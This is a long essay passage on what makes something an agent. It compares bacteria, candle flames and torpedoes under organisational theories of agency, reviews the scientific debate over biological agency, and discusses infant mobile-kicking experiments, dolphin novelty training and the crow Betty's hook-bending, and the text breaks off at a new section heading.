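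The bacterium has the same kind of control as the torpedoes and tortoises. An engineer could give a small boat the same rule, with a chemical sensor, a short memory and a motor that occasionally spins the boat round. The bacterium can also follow a useless signal, as the torpedo followed noisemakers. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim toward it. In these cases, chemotaxis depends on what binds to the receptors, whether or not it nourishes the cell.

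### Parts that produce each other

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from machines by autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react, and these reactions make, among other things, the fats in the membrane. *Interrogating artificial agency*, a 2025 paper, explains that in this tradition a system's goals are its own because they help keep it alive.

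The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio gave a more exact account in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*. They call something a constraint if it shapes a process and stays essentially unchanged while the process lasts. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up, and a riverbank constrains the river. In a cell, each constraint exists because other constraints help to produce it, and each helps to produce others in turn. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence closure, though the cell is not closed in the ordinary sense, since it needs a constant supply of matter and energy.

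The bacterium builds constraints such as its flagella and receptors, partly from food that swimming helped it to reach. A candle flame also helps to sustain itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. The wick controls how much wax reaches the flame, but the flame does not produce this constraint and slowly destroys it. A torpedo's running produces none of its constraints, such as its rudder and hull.

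This is why feedback alone is supposed to be insufficient. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as more fundamental than feedback, and warns that calling every stable system an agent erases an important distinction. Some systems generate their own norms through their organisation, while others only appear to have a goal, which an observer, a designer or an outside force assigned to them. On this account, the torpedo belongs in the second group however well it steers.

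### Three conditions and three cases

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) turns these ideas into a test with three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. It starts from the view that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment.

A system has individuality if it defines its own identity and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them together. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A stronger reason to deny that a torpedo has individuality is that it doesn't make or maintain its hull. The argument about observers is weaker because the hull separates the torpedo from the sea whether or not anyone is watching.

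Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still seems to be doing something. (The 1943 classification had counted soaring birds as passive for exactly this reason.) They also considered statistical measures of influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are nearly indistinguishable on the way down. Their solution was to require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction. They wrote this as

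d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), Δ*p* = *H*(*S*).

Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. The third holds only for a certain period, during which the system alone changes *p*, one of the conditions on which the first two equations depend. For the diver, this happens when she jumps and her muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air.

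Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by a norm it generates itself, and so can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to follow its orbit. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease meets the first two conditions because it comes from her own body, but it is not an action because it follows no norm of hers. The reverse is true when a mother cat warms her kitten, because the warmth serves the kitten's needs but comes from the mother.

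Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium swimming toward food as an agent. The same conditions can be applied to the flame and the torpedo:

| Condition | Bacterium | Candle flame | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Yes: it produces its parts and its boundary | Doubtful: its processes sustain one another, but it makes no wick or wax | No: a factory made its parts |
| Interactional asymmetry | Yes: it changes how often it tumbles | Doubtful: its heat melts its own fuel, but it does nothing different when fuel runs short | Yes, in the plain sense that it turns its own rudder |
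| Normativity | Yes: reaching food keeps it going | No: nothing in it corrects a threat to its burning | No: hitting the ship was the navy's aim |

The flame is hard to exclude. The full definition requires a network of processes that each depend on, and support, at least one other, and the flame's melting, burning and rising air arguably meet that requirement. It also requires changes that help to maintain some of these processes, and melting the wax does so. But the flame lacks regulation, which Barandiaran and colleagues also require. An agent must compensate for departures from its norm, whereas a flame in a draught just flickers and may go out.

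Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency raise a problem for the bacterium too. They require the system as a whole to do the regulating, because a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, acts like an outside constraint. The receptors that make *E. coli* swim toward useless chemicals resemble such a subsystem. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that they mean chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, and *E. coli* has some of this, since one of its receptors responds to changes in the cell's own energy production. This metabolism-dependent chemotaxis is therefore better evidence of agency than the bacterium's better-known swimming toward particular chemicals.

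The torpedo fails more clearly. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) attribute a machine's apparent agency to the people who made it, and they think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, consider life sufficient but not necessary for agency, because a network of habits or of patterns in a nervous system might also sustain itself. A machine could therefore meet their conditions without being alive, but steering well would not be enough.

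### Whether the whole cell causes anything

Someone might accept all this and still think that the bacterium does nothing. CheY switched the motor, the motor turned the flagella, and there seems to be nothing left for the cell to do. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, address this worry. They distinguish three ways in which the agent can drop out of the explanation: physics at the smallest scale may do all the causing, or one part of the organism may, or the environment may. Their answer is a list of eight criteria:

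1. thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings
2. persistence: the system lasts long enough to have effects
3. endogenous activity: the system is active without an outside stimulus
4. holistic integration: the parts depend on each other too closely for one part to be the whole cause
5. low-level indeterminacy: the smallest-scale physical state does not fix everything that happens next
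6. multiple realisability: different arrangements of the parts can amount to the same state of the whole
7. historicity: the system's past has shaped how it now responds
8. agent-level normativity: things can go well or badly for the system as a whole

The first two correspond roughly to individuality, the third to interactional asymmetry and the last to normativity. The other four are mainly meant to answer the three objections about causes. Potter and Mitchell treat every criterion as a matter of degree, so they can call one organism more of an agent than another, whereas under the 2009 conditions a system either is an agent or is not.

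The bacterium meets most of the criteria on the list. Its receptors pass on a signal about serine without letting the serine in, so the effect depends on the state of the cell as well as on what is outside. It also tumbles without any stimulus. Its pattern persists while its atoms are continually replaced, whereas the torpedo, like a rock, persists by being hard. Matter flows through the flame as it does through the cell, but the flame does not make a boundary that shelters it from outside conditions.

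The fifth criterion is the most demanding, because it makes agency depend on an unsettled question in physics. If the smallest-scale events turned out to determine everything, a bacterium would fail the criterion without any change in how it lives. Anyone who thinks a spider would still be walking across its web in such a world will want to drop the criterion, which the 2009 conditions don't require.

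### From staying alive to having a norm

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that self-maintenance gives rise to norms. A cell's parts break down, and only the cell's own activity replaces them. Some conditions allow this activity to continue and others end it. They conclude that there is something the cell ought to do for its own continued existence, not to satisfy an observer. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

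The argument's doubtful step is the inference from what a system needs to what is good for it. A flame needs oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that oxygen is good for the flame or that a flame has failed when it goes out. It is a fact of chemistry that a cell will die without sugar. To conclude from this that the cell ought to find sugar, we must already assume that staying alive counts as a success for the cell, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

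The best reply is that the cell, unlike the flame, has parts that detect and counteract threats to its survival, and it has them only because earlier activity of the same kind kept it going. The cell's regulation is therefore organised around survival, which gives a standard of success that nobody had to bring in from outside. We had to ask what the German navy wanted before we could decide whether the torpedo made a mistake in chasing a noisemaker. When *E. coli* swims up a gradient of a chemical it cannot use, the swimming is a mistake by the cell's own standard, because it uses energy and gains nothing.

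But something can keep a cell going without being good for it in any richer sense. Some *E. coli* cells carry plasmids, small rings of DNA, with genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. If the cell loses the plasmid, the antidote runs out first and the poison kills the cell. Making the antidote therefore keeps the cell alive, though the cell would not need it if it had never acquired the plasmid. A defender can say that the antidote is good for the cell as it now is, just as another dose relieves an addict's withdrawal. That seems right, but it means that we can use self-maintenance to judge only what is good for a system as it is now organised, however unfortunate that organisation is.

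### Organisms that give up their lives

Organisms also do things that kill them. In some strains of *E. coli*, a minority of cells make a toxin called a colicin and burst open to release it. The toxin kills competing bacteria, while the cell's relatives are immune and benefit from the extra room. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological agency* (2025), give the example of *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and soon die. Males kept away from females live longer.

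Bursting and mating to death are elaborate, well-coordinated activities, and biologists regard them as working properly. A male *Antechinus* that avoided females and lived another year would seem to have gone wrong. Yet if an organism's norms come only from maintaining itself, both activities are failures.

Moreno, Mossio and their colleague Cristian Saborido tried to deal with reproduction by extending the self-maintaining system across generations. Parents and offspring then belong to one larger organisation, which mating helps to maintain. This accounts for *Antechinus*, and something similar could be said of the colicin-producing cells and their relatives. However, the norm then belongs to a lineage, when it was supposed to belong to the individual. The male is serving something larger than himself, so his position is a little more like the torpedo's than the theory was meant to imply.

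Natural selection explains these cases more directly. The males' ancestors left more offspring by mating to exhaustion than by mating less, and the bursting cells helped relatives that carried the same genes. On this view, an organism's goal is whatever past selection favoured, and survival is only one example.

The drawback is that goals then depend entirely on ancestry. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell from simple chemicals, sugar would keep the copy alive just as it does an ordinary cell. But the copy would have no goals, because it has no ancestors that underwent selection. The organisational account fits this case more naturally, though neither account fits both the newly made cell and the dying marsupial well.

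### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* that calling organisms agents doesn't help to explain their seemingly goal-directed behaviour. In their view, mechanisms explain how a behaviour works and natural selection explains why it tends to be useful, which leaves nothing for agency to explain. For example, saying that a wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing doesn't identify which signals start the process or explain why it sometimes fails.

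They also argue that behaviour alone cannot show what a system's goal is. Animals reliably die, wherever they start from, and reliably stay close to the ground, but nobody concludes that dying or staying close to the ground is their goal. They think experiments can't test whether the whole organism caused something either, because researchers can't disturb the whole without disturbing its parts. They suspect that the idea of biological agency is appealing because of its association with human psychology, where choosing and being passive have a clear meaning.

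DiFrisco and Gawne mainly target a 2022 paper by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, who proposed agency as a way to fill gaps left by gene-centred explanations. They treat accounts of agency based on self-maintaining cells separately. They accept that a cell's parts may be organised to maintain the cell, but they think biologists can describe this without the word "agency". So their critique, if it succeeds, shows that the difference between a bacterium and a torpedo may not need to be called "agency", not that the two are alike.

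In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that they had made a category mistake, because agency is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, not a rival explanation. Photosynthesis also consists entirely of light absorption, electron transfers and other molecular events, but biologists still consider it real. Ball adds that adaptation can be used to predict that hares will run from foxes, but not which way a particular hare will turn.

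Ball compares agency to photosynthesis, and he is right that a real phenomenon can consist entirely of smaller processes. But a biologist can measure how much oxygen a leaf gives off, and nobody has a comparable measure of agency. His point about the hare is weaker, because a detailed study of the hare's brain might predict its turn without mentioning agency. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that a scientific account of agency must meet two requirements, causal location and explanatory indispensability. The organisational account has a good answer to the first, because it specifies which arrangement of processes makes a cell an agent. The dispute with DiFrisco and Gawne is largely about the second.

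The two sides had not come much closer by the summer of 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco maintains that the claim that organisms devise their own goals can't be tested unless the organisms can report on their own mental states. Sultan answers that her idea of agency involves nothing "spooky", requires no conscious desire and can be tested. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that agency is often just a fancy word for an organism's ability to vary its responses, which biologists have always known about. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) want to judge talk of goals by whether it can be tested and leads to new discoveries. That is at least the sort of evidence DiFrisco and Gawne had asked for.

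Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They propose a thought experiment in which we move something elsewhere in its normal environment. A bacterium or a whole hive of honey bees would carry on and reproduce. A heart or a gene would not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger. Anything that passes this test is a candidate for having goals, but Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether it has them.

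Bourrat and Barron also allow biologists to speak of goals as a shorthand, even for hearts and genes, when it helps. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, people once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which hid how much the workers control her. The test is also quite easy to pass. A flame would pass it, because if moved elsewhere in a dry forest it would keep burning and start new fires, but Bourrat and Barron limit their proposal to biological systems, so they don't have to include flames.

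Potter, a supporter of biological agency, told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop measurable indicators of its different dimensions. Without such indicators, biologists cannot say how much more agency a spider has than a bacterium, even though they can describe in detail how a bacterium maintains itself and finds food.

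## The infant who finds that kicking moves a mobile

A bacterium doesn't distinguish changes it has caused from changes that merely happen. It responds to extra serine in much the same way whether it swam to the serine or an experimenter added it. People can usually tell the two apart. Someone who switches on a lamp knows that she did it, and is surprised if the lamp comes on by itself. Some psychologists think agency begins when a creature discovers that it makes things happen, and they look for this discovery in infants who cannot yet crawl or speak.

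### A cord, an ankle and a mobile

In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn Rovee (later Rovee-Collier) and D. T. Rovee tested 18 infants aged 9 to 12 weeks. *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. Each infant lay on its back under a mobile with seven to ten wooden figures. For the first three minutes it watched the mobile and kicked about 10 times a minute. Rovee and Rovee then ran a silk cord from its left ankle to the bar that held the mobile, so that kicking shook the figures, and kicking harder or faster shook them more.

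Over the next five minutes the infants' kicking rose to 30 or 40 kicks a minute and stayed high for the rest of the 15-minute phase. After the experimenters unhooked the cord, kicking returned to its original rate within about five minutes.

Infants might kick more simply because a jiggling mobile excites them, so Rovee and Rovee gave other infants the same sights, sounds and tugs at the ankle, but at times unrelated to their kicks. The infants who controlled the mobile kicked about three times as often. When Rovee-Collier and her colleagues switched control of the mobile from one leg to the other in 1978, three-month-olds switched the leg they favoured, which general excitement would not explain either.

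The usual explanation was that infants find it rewarding to see the mobile move, so they repeat the movement that produces it. But they also seem to react to being in control. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment by the psychologist John Watson in which two-month-olds controlled a hanging toy by moving their heads. They moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy, while infants who had no control over it did not. The smiles may express pleasure at being in control, though the infants may also have taken the toy for a social partner because it responded to them.

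### Kelso's moment of discovery

The neuroscientist J. A. Scott Kelso thought that researchers had used the mobile to study memory and learning but overlooked what it could reveal about agency. In *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*, Kelso (2016) recalls an earlier observation by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who tied a string from a rattle to the right arm of his son Laurent, aged nearly three months. The first shake frightened Laurent. By the second or third, he was swinging his right arm regularly and keeping the left almost still, and Piaget concluded that the swinging was intentional.

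Kelso proposed that agency originates in such episodes. An infant's first kicks are spontaneous. When one moves the mobile, the sight and sound lead the infant to kick more, which moves the mobile more. This is positive feedback, in which a change produces more change in the same direction, unlike the torpedo's negative feedback. According to Kelso, the infant and the mobile then rather suddenly begin to act as one coordinated system, and the infant realises that it is making the mobile move. He compared this to a phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing.

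He and the physicist Armin Fuchs had already put the idea into three equations:

d²*x*/d*t*² + (*γ* + *αx*²) d*x*/d*t* + (*ω*₀² + *δx*²)*x* = 0

d²*y*/d*t*² + *ε* d*y*/d*t* + *Ω*₀²*y* = *cx*

d*δ*/d*t* = *ay*² − *κδ*

Here *x* is the position of the leg and *y* that of the mobile. The first equation keeps the leg swinging, faster as *δ* grows. The second describes a mobile that swings at its natural rate, gradually settles, and responds to the leg with strength *c*, which is zero when there is no cord. In the third, the mobile's movement increases *δ*, while *κ* makes *δ* fade. Kelso and Fuchs interpret *a* as the infant's attention.

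With their values, the leg kicks about 10 times a minute when *δ* is 0 and about 32 times when *δ* is 5. If the experimenter then unhooks the cord, *δ* loses about 63 per cent of its value each minute. The leg slows to roughly 21 kicks a minute after one minute and is almost back to 10 after five, much as in the 1969 experiment.

The model also produces a sudden jump in kicking if the mobile swings freely enough. Kicking then rises only a little while *a* is below a critical value and about triples once *a* is above it. If friction damps the mobile more strongly, there is no threshold, and kicking just gets faster as attention increases.

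The jump in kicking is a doubtful sign that the infant has realised it is the cause, because the equations reproduce the rise and fall in kicking without representing any such realisation. Kelso could reply that the equations describe the change from outside, and that the realisation is what this change is like for the infant. But the model's success in matching kicking rates does not support that further claim.

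### Why pauses matter

Kelso complained that researchers had recorded how often the infant kicked but, as far as he knew, never how the mobile moved. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked both the infant and the mobile with infrared cameras. Their 16 infants were three to four months old. Each infant first lay under a still mobile for up to two minutes, then watched for up to two minutes while an experimenter made it turn. For up to six minutes after that, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that controlled the mobile's motor. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still.

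| Stage | Average movement of the tethered foot, in metres per minute |
|---|---|
| Experimenter turns the mobile | 6.07 |
| First minute with the ribbons on | 6.42 |
| Each infant's most active minute with the ribbons on | 10.12 |
| After the experimenters detached the ribbons | 10.30 |

Sloan and colleagues think two findings count against the idea that the mobile's movement rewards kicking, but neither is decisive. The first is that infants moved 34 per cent less when the experimenter started the mobile than they had before. Learning by reward requires the reward to follow the kick, so it doesn't predict that infants will kick more when the mobile turns regardless of what they do. The second is that infants did not slow down significantly after losing control of the mobile, but a habit learned through reward can last a few minutes after the reward stops.

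The rise is also easy to overestimate. If the 34 per cent compares the same averages, infants moved about 9 metres a minute at the start, and even their most active tethered minute averaged only slightly more. Much of the increase was recovery from the stillness the moving mobile had caused. All the infants went through the stages in the same order, so growing restlessness could have raised the later figures.

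The more original finding concerns the pauses. With the ribbons on, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for a little over two. An infant that kicked without stopping would see the mobile turn without stopping, and could not rule out that something else was driving it. A common measure of contingency, the degree to which one event depends on another, shows why:

contingency = P(mobile moves | infant kicks) − P(mobile moves | infant is still)

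If the mobile moves 90 per cent of the time when the infant kicks and 10 per cent of the time when the infant is still, the contingency is 0.8. If it moves 90 per cent of the time in both cases, the contingency is 0 and the infant has no control over it. An infant that never stops kicking cannot estimate how often the mobile moves without kicks.

Kelso suggests in *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* that the infants were in a sense running their own experiment. Their pauses gave them the information an experiment would need, but they may not have paused in order to get it. A simpler explanation, offered in the 2023 study itself, is that infants freeze when they see something new move. On this account, their kick started the mobile, its movement made them freeze, and they kicked again when it stopped.

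To find moments of discovery, Sloan and colleagues located the point at which each infant's movement increased fastest. One boy doubled his activity within a minute, about a minute and a half after the experimenters attached the ribbons, while a girl was still slowly speeding up after six minutes. The standard test, a rise to 150 per cent of the starting rate, would have classed the two together, which is a good reason to study infants one by one. However, every rising curve is steepest somewhere, so a steepest point is not in itself evidence of a discovery. Physical systems usually fluctuate more and more as they approach a phase transition, but only some of the infants did so beforehand. In others, including the boy, the fluctuations shrank.

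The university's press release, *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of 'Conscious Awareness'* (Galoustian, 2023), went well beyond this evidence. The cameras recorded the movements of the infants' feet and the mobile, and the infants could not report what they were aware of.

### Babies made of software

In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and three colleagues published simulations of an artificial infant they called a babybot. The babybot did not represent causes and effects, but it came to move the limb connected to a simulated mobile more than its other limbs, as real infants do.

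A program could do this by making its most recent movement slightly more likely whenever something pleasant happens. Reinforcement learning uses the same principle. If only the left leg moves the mobile, the program will end up kicking mostly with that leg, even though it stores no information that the leg moves the mobile.

The infants may still have a sense of agency, meaning the experience of bringing about an effect oneself. The simulations show only that increased kicking doesn't prove it, because a mechanism without that experience can produce the same increase. According to Brain Products' *From Movement to Action*, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues think that a sense of agency requires a causal model of one's actions and their effects. The babybot had no such model, and the infants' kicking doesn't reveal whether they had one. Kelso mentions an infant who doubled her activity with the mobile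 but otherwise showed no sign of having discovered what she could do, so real infants may also kick more without a sense of agency.

### When the mobile stops responding

When a mobile stops responding, some infants move even more, which psychologists call an extinction burst. Adults do something similar when they flick a failed light switch several times before giving up. The babybot showed no such burst when its simulated mobile stopped responding. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues therefore suggested that the burst is better evidence of a causal model than the earlier rise in movement.

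To test this, van Pelt, Hunnius and their colleagues recorded the brain activity of infants aged 3 to 4.5 months (*From movement to action*, 2020). When the infants' movements stopped having an effect, some of them showed an electrical response typical of a violated expectation. Those infants also had a stronger burst of movement in the connected limb than the others. This suggests that some infants of that age, but not all, already expect their movements to have an effect.

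By 2025, however, simulated infants were producing bursts too. In *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025) modelled an experiment in which infants sucked a pacifier that made a sound when they pressed it hard enough. In some phases the pitch followed the pressure, and in others it was random. Real two-month-olds had adjusted their sucking to the kind of sound, but newborns had not. The simulated two-month-olds stored the last five sounds, and the simulated newborns stored only the last one.

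In the version that learned from rewards, 17 of the 20 simulated two-month-olds pressed harder when the sounds stopped, although nobody had programmed them to. The increase was about eleven times as large as in the simulated newborns. It was much weaker in a second version, which learned by reducing its own errors. The reward-based version had gone through the whole experiment ten times, whereas real infants went through it once.

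Unlike the babybot, these programs learned to predict what sound a given pressure would make, so they don't refute Zaadnoordijk's suggestion. A burst may therefore still indicate that a system predicts the effects of its movements. But hardly anyone would say that a prediction network with ten hidden units experiences agency, so the burst is weak evidence of that experience.

A burst is also hard to find reliably. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 30 infants aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated their sounds. During three minutes with the toy, the infants' vocalising rose by about 5 per cent every 15 seconds. After the experimenter switched the toy off, vocalising appeared to rise and then fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

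Even the first result is fragile, since the rise was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first 15 seconds. They had also excluded 24 other infants who became too upset to finish. The burst may have been missing because three minutes was too short. In an earlier study, seven-month-olds who had spent 20 minutes with a responsive partner did vocalise more when the responses stopped.

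### Telling the explanations apart

Better evidence would come from infants who use what they have learned in a new way. Suppose an infant has learned that looking at one place produces a bell sound and looking at another produces a buzzer. If it then hears the bell and looks at the place that produced it, it has connected a particular effect with a particular movement. A general tendency to repeat rewarded movements wouldn't explain why it looked there rather than at the other place. The review *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reports a study of this kind in which 12-month-olds succeeded and 7-month-olds did not.

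Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to whether infants respond to a contingency and too little to whether they control what they do. They showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months a plain surface hiding a picture, which the infants could uncover by moving their gaze across the surface. An infant can steer its gaze toward the parts that are still covered, whereas kicking faster requires no steering. The task therefore tests for something close to what Frankfurt calls guidance.

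None of these tests measures the experience itself. One popular theory is that people feel they caused something when the brain's prediction of what a movement will do matches what the senses report. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, in *A match does not make a sense*, question whether such a match is enough. A robot vacuum cleaner could predict how far each turn of its wheels will carry it and confirm the prediction without feeling anything. Researchers can ask older children about their experience. According to *Intentional binding effect in children*, five-year-olds can distinguish a voluntary leg movement from a knee-jerk reflex.

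### Acting without the sense of agency

People can act without much sense of agency, and they can feel they did something they did not do. A driver deep in conversation changes gear and hardly notices. A pedestrian who presses the crossing button just before the lights would have changed anyway may feel that she stopped the traffic. If acting required a sense of agency, we could not say that a spider walks across its web until we knew what, if anything, the spider feels as it walks.

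Discovering one's effects matters more for intentional action. Before the infant learns what the cord does, its kicks shake the mobile, but it can't be kicking in order to shake it. On Davidson's definition, shaking the mobile is not yet the infant's action, unless the kick was intentional under some other description. Once the infant learns that kicking shakes the mobile and kicks for that purpose, shaking the mobile is its action. Kelso defines agency as action toward an end, and his theory is best suited to explaining this kind of change. He goes further when he claims that the infant also experiences itself as an agent for the first time.

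A machine can meet part of this condition. The simulated infants with the pacifier learned what their own movements would do, which neither the torpedo nor Walter's tortoises could learn. But the programmers had decided in advance that the infants should seek new sounds and avoid effort.

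## Crows, porpoises and children that make something new

People who deny that machines act often say that a machine only carries out what somebody has already worked out, whereas living things come up with something new. A product, a method or a purpose can be new. A cook who swaps apples for quinces makes a new product, a quince tart, by an old method. If she works out how to bake it on a hot car engine, her method is new as well, though her purpose, to eat a tart, is still old.

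Producing something new is poor evidence of action by itself, and how the new thing came about matters more. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces one that nobody has ever seen, whether a person or a machine does the shuffling.

### Porpoises that got fish for novelty

In the 1960s Karen Pryor was head trainer at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii. She and a colleague wanted to show audiences the first step in training a porpoise, which is to reward something the animal happens to do. They let a trained female porpoise called Malia (biologists now call these animals rough-toothed dolphins) into the tank and gave her no cue. She slapped her tail, apparently in annoyance, and got a fish, so she kept slapping it for the rest of the show. At the next show the trainers didn't reward tail slaps, but rewarded her for throwing herself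 out of the water and landing on her side.

*The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) reports that after 14 shows the trainers felt they were running out of ordinary behaviour to reward. At the fifteenth, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back, stuck her tail in the air and coasted about 15 feet. Over the next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew and drew long curves in the silt with the tip of her back fin.

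The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked at the institute next door, urged the trainers to repeat this under proper observation. Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly did so with Hou, a young female with no similar experience, and published the results in 1969. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) summarises the procedure. The plan was to reward a new type of movement in each session, and any movement outside normal swimming could count. The trainer blew a whistle during the movement and then gave Hou a small fish. One observer above the water and another watching through the tank's glass walls recorded what she did. The records cover 32 sessions, which lasted from a few minutes to half an hour.

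At first Hou usually began with whatever had last earned her a fish and, when that failed, swam in circles. She once repeated the same leap and circle 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. In session 15 she tried three old behaviours without success, then slapped her tail, got a fish and slapped it 17 times. In session 16, which began ten minutes later, she started twisting and somersaulting as soon as the trainer appeared, and went through eight kinds of behaviour, four of them completely new. (Pryor and Chase date this burst to the sixteenth day of training, but with two or three sessions a day it would have come much earlier.) Hou produced more new behaviours in later sessions, and the trainers stopped after session 33 because they could no longer tell her movements apart well enough to describe them.

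Bateson thought Hou had learned something about the whole series of sessions. Hou must have compared them to realize that the trainers wanted a new movement each time, since no single session could have taught her that.

Frustration could also explain the new behaviour, since animals generally vary what they do more when a reward stops coming, and some of the variations will be new. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the 1969 report leaves it questionable whether the trainers had reinforced novelty itself. Hou's burst began before anything in that session had gone unrewarded, which is some evidence against simple frustration. But the trainers also broke their own rule many times. They sometimes rewarded old behaviour to keep her going, coaxed her into new movements step by step, and threw her fish she had not earned because they feared she would stop cooperating.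 Only one animal was fully recorded, so it is hard to say which part of this treatment produced the change.

Hou could also have succeeded by not repeating anything that had already earned a fish, which is a simpler rule than "do something new". *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited* (Kuczaj and Eskelinen, 2014) describes how three bottlenose dolphins were taught a signal that meant roughly this. A dolphin could use any behaviour, familiar or not, that it had not already used in the session. The dolphins took 69 to 74 sessions to master the task, and the best of them, Leo, once produced 24 different behaviours in a row. Kuczaj and Eskelinen call the word "creative" a bit of a misnomer here, since the task mainly tests memory. Still, all three dolphins sometimes did things that no trainer had rewarded. They often built on their last response, for example by making a sound, then making it while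 swimming in a circle, then adding a spit.

A program with a memory and a list of movements to combine could follow the same rule. But it probably would not match what the first two animals did after their training, without being asked. Hou learned to leap over the partitions between tanks to reach other porpoises. Malia once jumped out of the water, skidded across six feet of wet pavement and tapped a trainer on the ankle with her snout.

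### Betty's hook

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty seemed to offer a clearer case of invention. She and a male were choosing between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. When the male took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook.

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik then gave the pair only a straight piece of garden wire, nine centimetres long. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. The experimenters excluded another seven trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the tube and could not get it back. Including those, Betty succeeded in nine of 17 trials. She wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She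 had used ready-made hooks before but had never seen anyone bend one. As far as the experimenters knew, her only experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

Betty became a textbook example of animal intelligence, but researchers had seen very little of how wild crows of her species make tools. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes how 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten deliberately bent the stems. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled with the bill, and one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them much further than the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull on soft wire makes a sharp hook.

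Betty lived in the wild until people caught her as a young bird. She may therefore have applied an old routine to a new material, in which case the wire hook was a new product made by an old method. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood the task or invented a solution. They suggest that it would have helped to run a simple control in which the crow could get the food without bending the wire. If she had bent it anyway, habit would be the better explanation.

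Two details favour Betty. In all but one of the trials she first tried the straight wire, for about 15 seconds on average, so she was not just bending every wire she picked up. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools by bending* (2006), Weir and Kacelnik also report giving her aluminium strips that she could not shape by repeating her earlier movements. She soon found new ways to bend them, and when a strip was already too bent to use, she straightened it appropriately in four of five trials. But wild crows also adjust the shape of their tools, and Rutz and colleagues point out that Betty developed these techniques over several trials.

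*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* distinguishes making an old tool from a new material, changing an old type of tool for a new purpose, and inventing a completely new type. Betty's hook belongs to the first kind, since her species already makes hooks from twigs. Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a stronger case. Captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks, although nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to find food, but rooks might bend twigs when building nests.

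### Children and the same bucket

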